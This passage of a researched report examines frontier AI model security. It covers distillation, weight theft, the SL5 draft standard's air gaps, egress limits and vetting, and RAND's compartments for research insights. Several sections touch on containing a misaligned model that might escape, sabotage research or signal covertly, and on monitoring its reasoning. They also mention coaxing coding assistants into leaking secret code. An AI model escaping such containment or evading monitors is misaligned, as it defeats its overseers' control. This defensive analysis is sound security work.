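DeepSeek has given the clearest answer of the accused companies, though it did so before Anthropic's accusation. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. That reply covers only OpenAI and the first R1, so it doesn't address what Anthropic and the agencies said later. In February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's figures.

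The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. They object that the Chinese companies gained access in breach of the American companies' terms of use. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, puts the word "attack" in quotation marks when describing what the Chinese companies did.

The copying can reasonably be called theft, because the copiers hid who they were, used accounts they weren't entitled to and took something that had cost billions of dollars to develop. Others object that the copiers paid for the answers, and that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

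The law doesn't settle the matter either. US copyright protects only what a human author has created, which probably leaves out most of a model's answers. Breaking the terms of use is a breach of contract, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. Trade-secret law may reach further. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Distillation is quite similar, since any one answer is harmless and the value lies in having millions.

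Whether an incident is called theft or a breach of contract makes little difference to an AI company's security staff. It matters more to a government, because theft would justify prosecutions and sanctions, and a breach of contract normally wouldn't.

### Why the record may be misleading

Most of these cases became known because someone was careless or wanted attention. The people who leaked the two sets of weights published them. Google discovered most of what Ding had taken after he publicly promoted his company. OpenAI's staff found an object behind a television. A competent foreign intelligence service that copied a file of weights would do none of these things and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

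If a quiet theft by a state has a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years, the chance that three such thefts would all stay secret for that long is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If the chance of exposure were one in two, it would be about 12 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance of exposure, but the fact that Ding went undetected for 19 months at Google, which has better security staff than most companies, suggests that it isn't high. A company that discovers a theft may also keep it quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

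Distillation is some evidence that model weights have not been stolen. If Moonshot had held the weights of Claude Fable 5, it would have had little need to collect the model's answers through disguised accounts. So the Chinese companies probably don't have those weights. This is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, which might keep a stolen model for its own hackers and not share it with a private company. There may have been no thefts at all, but that is far from certain, and the lack of recorded thefts doesn't prove that present security works.

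### How long a stolen file stays valuable

A thief who wants model weights could instead wait for an equally good open model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still put the gap at a few months at most. Stealing a closed model's weights on the day of its release would therefore give someone who only wants a capable model without safeguards a head start of about three months.

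The head start would often be longer than this estimate, which compares released models. A thief might take an unreleased one, and if it is two months from release, the head start grows to five months. The average also comes from general benchmarks, on which a model trained on another model's answers may look better than it is. An open model could match a closed one on mathematics and still be much worse at finding security flaws.

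The weights also keep some of their value after the head start ends. Anyone who holds them can search on their own machines for inputs that get past the model's safeguards, then use those inputs against the version the company still sells. The holder can also distil the model using all of its output probabilities, and the company has no account to close, so a rival could keep learning from the model after better ones had appeared.

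The three-month gap is also partly a result of distillation. If the Chinese companies rely on answers from American models as much as the agencies believe, blocking the copying would make open models fall further behind. Stolen weights would then stay ahead of open models for longer, so the American companies would need to guard their weights better than they do now.

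## A defence-grade standard for model weights: the SL5 draft

RAND (2024) set out its five security levels and wrote that nobody could yet reach the fifth. Companies would first have to develop some of the equipment, and would probably need help from the national security agencies. In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a plan for reaching that level. The standard takes rules that the US government wrote for its own sensitive systems and adapts them to AI data centres. It also covers research know-how, but its strictest measures protect model weights.

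### What RAND asked for

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware wherever the safety of the weights depends on them. The weights sit on dedicated machines in a separate room, and nobody may bring a phone near them. All traffic passes through special-purpose devices that can carry a question in and an answer out but can't run an intruder's program. The hardware limits how much data can leave. RAND also asks for confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. Any change to the code that guards the weights has to wait about a day, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight.

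At SL5, the machines that train and study the model have no network connection. Armed guards stand watch, nobody works alone with the system, and staff regularly inspect every device for drill holes and swapped cables. Executives get physical protection in case someone threatens them. The company has no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could use any recovery method to steal keys, so losing a key means losing the data it protects.

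RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state with a stockpile of unknown software flaws may get through several at once.

A company that follows these rules still has to give paying customers access to the model. RAND proposed a much larger version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without releasing it. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities keep their most valuable keys in such devices. RAND's version would hold a whole model and answer questions with it, but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device that could do this.

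### The Task Force and its assumed attacker

Lisa Thiergart leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation. In May 2025 Thiergart put the group's membership at about 40. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100 members, from AI companies, data-centre operators and government security work. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a caveat that these people don't necessarily endorse all of it.

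The SL5 draft assumes an attacker in the top class on RAND's scale, a state operation with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to a billion dollars. Like RAND, it claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly thwart such an operation.

The SL5 draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, after which a company should be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as putting up buildings and getting chipmakers to change their designs. A company could make these preparations and put off the most disruptive working rules until it had a model that needed them.

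This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but six months is about twice the average time open models have taken to catch up with closed ones. A company that waits to decide until it sees a dangerous model will probably be too late to protect that model. The SL5 draft also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be a year or two from building its successor by itself. If these forecasts are right, the protection could arrive after the models it is meant for.

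Those automated researchers are the main reason for the standard. The SL5 draft assumes that the best models will earn more by doing AI research inside the company than by answering customers. The rest of the design relies on this assumption, because a company that depends on selling access to its best model can't disconnect that model from the internet.

The SL5 draft is an "overlay" on a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for US government systems. It copies the relevant NIST rules and adds what an AI company would have to do differently. It leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need. The plan is to add these later from the rules for cloud systems that hold classified military data.

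### An isolated network and its enclaves

Governments keep classified material on networks with no connection to the public internet, and the SL5 draft applies the same approach to a company's most important research. Training, experiments and internal use of the model all take place on one private, air-gapped network. This network may link several data centres and offices, including one in San Francisco, over encrypted connections, so some of its cables may run for long distances outside the company's property.

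An AI company also brings in far more outside material than a typical secret office does, including training data, program code and test questions. An attacker could plant something in any of these that makes a model misbehave. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated systems screen it and people review what the systems flag. According to the draft, no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so harmful material could still get in even if the air gap stops intruders from connecting directly. The draft requires companies to screen anyway and to pay for research into better methods.

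Within this network, the weights of the most capable models stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other. Researchers work outside the enclave and send questions to the model through a narrow interface. When the model designs an experiment and writes its code, that code also runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment where it can't access the weights.

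Only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave. The draft bans interactive programming there, so a researcher can't try a line of code on the weights, look at the result and try another. This would seriously inconvenience people who study how models work internally, since they often need direct access to the weights. The rules would also require replacing or thoroughly checking much of the software they use. RAND warned in 2024 that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other pieces of software.

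### How slowly the weights should leave

The draft relies on a hardware limit on outgoing data to stop a theft that gets past every other defence. This works only if the model is much bigger than the answers that have to leave the enclave.

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it out at one megabit per second takes about 93 days. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about two and a half years.

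The SL5 draft doesn't give a figure for the limit on outgoing data. It has each company choose one that suits its models and the attackers it expects, and lists the right threshold among its open questions. RAND, by contrast, suggested for SL4 that a year's outgoing data total no more than, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For SL5 it allowed at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network.

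But a thief might not need the whole terabyte. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve the file, and the model would still work fairly well. Many large models also consist partly of specialised sections, and RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. It advised companies to set their limits as though the file were at least ten times smaller.

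| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the full terabyte | Time for a reduced copy of 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2½ years | 93 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 per cent of the file a year (RAND, SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |

For a one-terabyte model, RAND's SL5 limit lets out twelve times as much data as its SL4 example, even though SL5 is the higher security level, and the two figures match only for a model of about 12 terabytes. The SL4 limit applies to network connections that run all the time, whereas the SL5 limit covers everything that leaves by any route, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each release. SL5 also includes all the SL4 rules, so a company would have to obey the stricter figure on any network connection it kept.

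One way to choose the limit, based on the table, is to make a theft take longer than the stolen model would stay ahead of models anyone can download. If open models catch up after three months, 0.1 megabits per second is just low enough for the reduced copy, while one megabit per second is far too high unless somebody notices the leak within about a week. A model with an unusually dangerous ability that open models lack would need a lower limit.

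### What the limit costs

A connection of 0.1 megabits per second can carry about 2,000 words of plain text a second. If each conversation runs at 50 words a second, the connection can support 40 conversations at once. At one megabit per second, it can support 400. Compressing the text might multiply these numbers by three or four, but they would still be far too small for a public service.

The SL5 draft doesn't address this problem. Its network has no systems that the public can reach, and it includes nothing like RAND's sealed device for serving customers. A company could sell a weaker model from ordinary data centres and keep its best one for itself. It could also guard a new model at SL5 until release and then accept a lower security level. Both options protect the unreleased models that Aschenbrenner worried about most, but under the second, a model loses SL5 protection just as the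 company starts to earn money from it.

The same narrow connection is much less of a problem for a company's own staff. It can carry about 33 gigabytes a month, or more than five billion words. A thousand researchers could each receive five million words, more than anyone can read. Thousands of AI agents working day and night would use up the allowance much sooner. The SL5 draft suggests sending out only summaries, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. The best model could also write only the plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Safety staff read the intermediate reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so if it were removed, they would need their monitoring tools inside the enclave.

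The burden is greater for companies that train a single model at several sites. In ordinary training, the machines have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters very frequently, and a full set of corrections can be about as large as the model. Exchanging a terabyte of corrections over a connection of one megabit per second would take three months.

The draft therefore requires companies to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers a terabyte every day moves as much data as a connection of 93 megabits per second. As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites could run reinforcement learning separately and combine their results once a day by courier. It acknowledges that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. A company might then have to do its largest training runs at a single site with enough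 electricity for all the chips.

Couriers also bypass the limit meant to slow theft. Someone who steals the disc has the whole file at once, so its safety depends on the encryption, where the company keeps the key, and the people carrying the disc.

### SCIF rules for a building full of chips

The draft's construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which tells US agencies how to build a SCIF. The room normally has no windows, and its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that sound can't easily pass through. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which can reveal what they are processing. Visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave sensitive material out in the room, or within fifteen if they lock it in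 approved containers.

The SL5 draft applies these rules to every place where someone could reach the protected network, including offices as well as data centres. It bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from all of them. Researchers could still hold a video call, but they would have to leave the protected area and couldn't show their screens.

The draft's cable rules are stricter than the government's. An ordinary SCIF needs armoured or alarmed cable only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the secure area. The draft requires it for all traffic from a weight enclave, even if it is encrypted. Racks that hold the best models also need their own shielding. The concern is that spies could pick up stray signals, and that an advanced model might deliberately use such signals to communicate.

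The directive was written for rooms that hold people and documents. An AI data centre has far more power cables and cooling pipes, and each makes a hole in the barrier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. The Task Force agrees that the old rules don't quite fit, and thinks SL5 may need an updated version of the directive. It would let companies apply fewer of the rules if they worry only about the theft of weights and keys, and more if they also fear sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need, and whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

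The SL5 draft also changes who approves the finished building. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building. This is much faster, and RAND didn't require government accreditation either. But the approver works for a company that may have spent billions of dollars on the building and wants to start using it. The SL5 draft itself asks whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. Outside reviewers with full access could provide some of that assurance without making the building a government site.

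### Never alone

US nuclear forces require two people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, so that no individual can steal, damage or misuse one. The SL5 draft applies this rule to both rooms and computer commands.

The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be in the secure area at all times. Only staff in the company's highest vetting tier, which stands in for a government clearance, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a chipmaker's repair technician, needs one of these staff to escort them throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. Hardware in a large data centre breaks down constantly, so the company would need many escorts or would have to leave broken machines idle for longer.

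Two people must approve any command that performs a sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one must be a top-tier custodian. The company can divide a cryptographic key between them so that neither half works alone. This is stronger than having two people click to approve in a software system, because an intruder who takes over the system still doesn't have the two halves of the key.

The two-person rule protects well against a single bribed or disaffected employee, but less well against a state that can recruit two people, or plant one who befriends the other. NIST suggests rotating the pairs for this reason. The rule also depends on the company knowing who it has let in, which is why the SL5 draft doubts that private vetting can be strong enough without government help.

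### Encryptors, chips and other parts

The SL5 draft requires two encryptors, devices that scramble everything on the line, in series on every link between sites. It copies the NSA's "Rule of Two," under which some users may protect classified data with commercial products if they use two layers from different suppliers. That way, a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data.

Government agencies and their contractors can also use encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. Private companies ordinarily can't, so the draft settles for the best commercial grade it considers practical and says the government's devices may be preferable if the state cooperates. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether the commercial grade is good enough, or even whether any number of encryptors can keep a state out of a long-distance connection.

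Using two suppliers protects a company if one of them has made a mistake or hidden a weakness in its product, but not if both products use the same encryption method and an attacker can break it.

For hardware supplies, the draft adopts NIST's guidance for federal agencies. Under this guidance, a company keeps a list of all its suppliers, checks their security, and passes its requirements down to their subcontractors. It also looks for counterfeit parts and examines important components with X-rays and electrical tests. The guidance recommends buying from several suppliers too, but so few firms design and make advanced chips that a frontier AI company can't easily do that. Where a company has no choice of supplier, the draft can only call for other precautions.

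The draft also calls for changes to the chips. An AI chip normally sits inside a computer whose main processor controls it, so an intruder who controls the computer may be able to read what the chip is working on. Under the draft, the chip should be designed to stay secure even if the rest of the computer is compromised. It should decrypt the weights only inside itself, run only signed code, encrypt its traffic with other chips and protect itself against physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide part of this, but they still rely on the main processor for some of the protection, and commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will withstand a physical attack.

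Nobody can add these features after the chip is made, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chipmaker is still designing it, and then wait years for the product. The SL5 draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. Of all the measures in the draft, this one probably depends most on suppliers and least on the AI companies, and it gives the strongest reason to start early.

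### From the draft to a building

The Task Force has begun to test its ideas. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, announces a prototype SL5 data centre that the group will build with frontier AI companies, and invites researchers to try to break its physical defences. *Guy*, a MATS page about one of the people who wrote the draft, describes the current work as "mock" data centres. These should show how much the rules slow people down, which nobody can learn from a document. Mock-ups can't test the rules against a thousand state specialists, because nobody can hire such a team.

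Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies need a national, government-backed programme to reach that level, partly because AI will make less well-funded attackers more capable. NIST's more modest *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and offers basic recommendations. According to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the analysis responds to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres. Neither the NIST analysis nor the Task Force's draft is binding on companies.

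### The briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already put a frontier model on a classified computer. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models. The laboratory had moved the machine to a classified network earlier that year. Scientists from America's three nuclear weapons laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

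In the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. Van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The SL5 draft's rule about carrying weights on physical media is practical for at least one kind of transfer, the one-time delivery of a finished model. OpenAI made such a delivery to Los Alamos, for a computer with a limited group of users. Los Alamos wasn't training a new frontier model with another site, which would have required a delivery every day.

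The example also shows how an air gap makes it harder to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. Ordinary customers could switch to GPT-5 at once, while the laboratory would need another delivery. The delay hardly matters for plutonium research, but it would matter much more to an AI company that improves its own models every few weeks, though that company would already have the new weights on its premises.

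The armed guards protected only one copy of o3. OpenAI had been selling access to the same model from commercial servers since April, so a thief could attack those instead of Los Alamos. The classified network protects the laboratory's nuclear data, but it can't protect OpenAI's weights unless every other copy is equally well guarded. The SL5 draft avoids this weakness by requiring all copies of the most important models to stay in enclaves, which also makes the standard hard to apply to a model on public sale.

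### Senator Warner's statement

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised doubts about how well the US government's own classified systems were protected. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, which relays a report in The Economist, Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

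If this is accurate, it is bad news for a plan that borrows so much from the government, but there is little public evidence for it. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traces the story to one quotation, relayed second-hand at a Senate hearing on 11 June, with almost no technical detail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* pointed out that no government agency had publicly confirmed the story and nobody had disclosed which systems were involved. A screenshot spread online with a claim that the NSA had confirmed the break-in. Virtual Uncle quotes more of what Warner said, including "thank God it was Anthropic", which sounds more like relief at who had built the tool than an announcement of a disaster.

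The break-in was also a controlled exercise, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*. The testers may have connected the model to a classified network, so that it never had to cross an air gap, or given it a password or an account. "Broke into" could mean taking full control of a system or finding one way to read a file it shouldn't have seen. Even if Warner repeated Rudd's words correctly, neither of them may have described the test precisely enough for an engineer to use.

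Mythos most likely found many flaws in the software behind the government's outer defences. That would fit what the model had already done to ordinary operating systems and browsers, and classified networks run much of the same software. This doesn't show that air gaps are useless, but it suggests that a company with an air gap should still secure the machines behind it. That supports adding separate enclaves, chips designed on the assumption that their host computers may be compromised, and a hardware limit on outgoing data, as the SL5 draft does.

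The result would be more troubling for the draft's central purpose. A company that adopts SL5 to protect automated AI researchers will put its most capable models behind the air gap and let them write and run code there all day. If one of them has hacking abilities like those of Mythos and tries to escape or sabotage the research, it already has the inside access that a foreign spy would spend years trying to get. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists containing frontier AI among the project's aims, and the draft classes a misaligned model as a kind of insider. According to the draft, many of the defences against states should also work against such a model, but measures designed specifically for it are left to a later version.

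## Keeping research ideas secret: clearances and compartments

To protect research ideas, a company has to control who learns them, because limiting bandwidth doesn't keep them from leaking. The one-megabit-per-second connection that would take three months to send a terabyte of weights can send ten kilobytes, or about 1,600 words, in less than a tenth of a second. A connection a hundred times slower would still take only eight seconds. A good description of a new training method may well fit in 1,600 words, and a researcher who remembers it doesn't need the connection at all.

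### Twenty experts and 44 ways to lose an idea

RAND published its plan for protecting algorithmic insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, worksheets from ten more who took part remotely, and 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The experts judged which of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out each kind of theft, and how well a company could defend against it. The team compared the two sets of scores to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

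Of the twenty experts, one came from AI research and one from AI safety. Nearly all the others were security specialists, three of them in human spying. The panel was therefore much better qualified to judge the threats than how much the defences would slow research. It also met almost a year before Mythos showed how well a model could hack, so its ratings of amateur attackers may already be too low.

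| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Using existing credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the encryption |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal secret code |
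| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing or seducing a researcher |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Bugging a meeting room |
| Physical access to systems | 9 | Stealing a laptop |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with open-source code the company uses |

Thirty-eight of these 44 methods were already on RAND's 2024 list for weights. One of the six additions is elicitation, in which a spy draws out a secret through apparently innocent conversation. At a conference, for example, the spy might say something slightly wrong about a training method and wait for a researcher to correct it. AI researchers are good targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details are secret.

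The experts thought even an amateur could exploit several of the weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks work because of the company's own mistakes, so a company should get basic security practices right before it builds soundproof rooms.

AI tools can also leak secrets between teams. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest part of a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and passwords from private projects. A company that restricts what its staff can read therefore has to restrict its AI agents in the same way.

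### One training recipe at five levels

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, which the US Army also used in its wartime atomic bomb project. It works largely by reducing the number of people who know a secret. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one person leaks it that year is about 63 per cent if a thousand people know it, but about 3 per cent if only thirty do.

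Each of RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, includes everything in the levels below it. A company also needs suitable protection for its weights, since a thief can work out some of the company's methods from them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

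Suppose an employee wants to know how the efficiency of a training recipe varies. Without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee who can sign in may still read the recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends only a summary of how the efficiency varies. The company relies on managers' judgement to keep the rest private.

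At ISL3 the company gives each compartment a code name and a list of members, and its computers enforce the list. A member of ALPINE, the recipe's compartment, writes Dr Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. Monitoring software raises an alert because no one in ALPINE has ever sent anything to her compartment before.

At ISL4, two members of ALPINE must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. If she uses the summary in a document of her own, the operating system restricts where she can send that document too. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over every server in her compartment still can't read ALPINE's files.

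At ISL5 she doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see the technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a disc or similar device.

| Level | Who may know the recipe | Where they may discuss it | Travel and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can sign in | Encrypted company systems | No special limits |
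| ISL2 | The training team and others who need it | Secure channels | No special limits |
| ISL3 | People on the compartment's list | Company devices, and rooms outsiders can't see into | Company devices only |
| ISL4 | People on the list; for the most sensitive files, nobody alone | Soundproof rooms, without phones or Wi-Fi | Trips need approval; remote work only from approved offices |
| ISL5 | People with clearances or equivalent vetting, who belong to no other top compartment | Approved secure buildings only | Travel restricted or forbidden; no remote work |

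The ISL4 rule that nobody may open the most sensitive files alone can help protect the files themselves, but it can't stop the people who read them from remembering the contents.

### What the levels cost

Every follow-up question Dr Chen asks at ISL5 has to go through the same process. She may also know something about the data that would improve the recipe, but neither she nor anyone in ALPINE will find out that it would help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the rule against belonging to several top compartments particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

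ISL3 causes some inconvenience, but defence contractors and other security-conscious firms work under similar rules. At ISL4, the rules extend to employees' private lives. Employees must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews their papers, blog posts and social media profiles when these might touch on sensitive work. Guards may search their bags when they leave. People with the most powerful access must take holidays, so that a stand-in might notice anything odd. Developers who work with sensitive insights can't use an outside company's AI coding assistant. At ISL5, some staff may have to live on or near the site, and the company makes no exceptions to the rules even when its systems fail.

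In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers would reject such conditions and join a startup if told to live in rural North Dakota. That would hurt security as well as research, because anyone who resigns takes what they know with them. Strict rules could therefore increase the risk from former employees, which RAND's experts thought even amateurs could exploit.

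The experts agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and about the need for compartments, but disagreed about physical protection at the higher levels. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential. The recorder that OpenAI found behind a television in 2026 partly supports the intelligence experts, because it shows that someone may try to bug an AI company. But regular searches of meeting rooms could have found it, and searches cost far less than rebuilding the office.

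Both sides of the dispute over productivity generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity. They disagreed mostly about values, specifically whether protecting the ideas was worth that loss. The answer depends on the idea. ALPINE's recipe is a good candidate for strict secrecy if few people need it, outsiders can't infer it from the finished model and rivals are unlikely to discover it soon. Strict secrecy is harder to justify for an idea that competitors will probably have within weeks.

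### What a state may ask and a company may not

Compartments limit what a spy can learn, but it is better to screen out spies before they are hired. Applicants for a US clearance fill in a long questionnaire called the SF-86. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish describes its questions about debts, gambling, relationships and foreign contacts as roughly what a blackmailer would want to know. Investigators check the answers and may interview friends and relatives. Some applicants also take a polygraph test, and the whole process can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Officials then weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

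A private company can ask for some of this information, but the law limits its methods. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, bar most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie detector test. They make an exception for a company investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, and let the government test certain people under its own rules. Neither exception allows an AI company to test every applicant.

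Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where a company that hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, who told a Senate committee that nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. The law protects honest applicants from false reports, but it would also let a spy learn what the company suspects.

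Discrimination law prevents most employers from hiring only citizens unless a law or government contract requires it. Companies also cannot search the government's intelligence files, which may hold the only evidence against a well-prepared spy.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including staff vetting. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. This would avoid the problem Lyons described, but a rejected candidate couldn't challenge evidence that neither they nor the company had seen.

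Government clearances would also give officials influence over who works at companies they may be in dispute with. Anthropic has already warned investors that its views on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). A company with that fear may hesitate to give the same government a say in its hiring.

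### Five sensitivity levels for staff

The US government grades its sensitive jobs at three levels, according to FindLaw. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has five, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", a version of the government's questionnaire that relies on sources a company can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

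Staff at the first two levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. Those at SenL-3 and above must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, staff must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 restricts what they may do after they leave. The levels depend on access to the most important models and infrastructure, so a researcher with a brilliant idea might have a lower level than a technician who looks after the weights.

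These rules might have drawn attention to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. A basic background check would probably have found nothing wrong. But he had also been a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that promotes technology in the Middle East, an outside tie of the kind SenL-3 covers. Many honest engineers have similar ties, so a report of this one would only have given OpenAI a reason to ask questions.

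The draft does not yet settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or how much monitoring would be allowed in states such as California and Illinois.

### Researchers from abroad

Those two gaps affect a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. Among authors at the leading AI conferences of 2024, wherever they worked, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff.

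These numbers overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because some of the researchers are Americans who studied abroad or immigrants who have since become citizens. Even so, RAND's ISL5 could exclude a great many researchers, because it limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. US export law can also restrict what a company shows its foreign employees.

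A company that applied ISL5 to most of its research would therefore lose many of the people whose ideas it wants to protect, and some of them might go to work in China. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them.

Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct and examining them more closely as their access grows. Most employees would need only basic checks, while the few who could copy the weights would undergo something close to a government background investigation. This is fairer than a ban and would probably catch more spies, since a foreign state can also recruit Americans. Vetting works less well against coercion. A researcher with a spotless record may still have parents in a country whose government is willing to threaten them, and the company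 can do little about that except limit how much any one person knows.

### The NSA after Snowden, and the stolen files

Edward Snowden had passed the background checks for his clearance when he copied a huge number of secret NSA files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the NSA "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other risky tasks. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits to find breaches of the rules.

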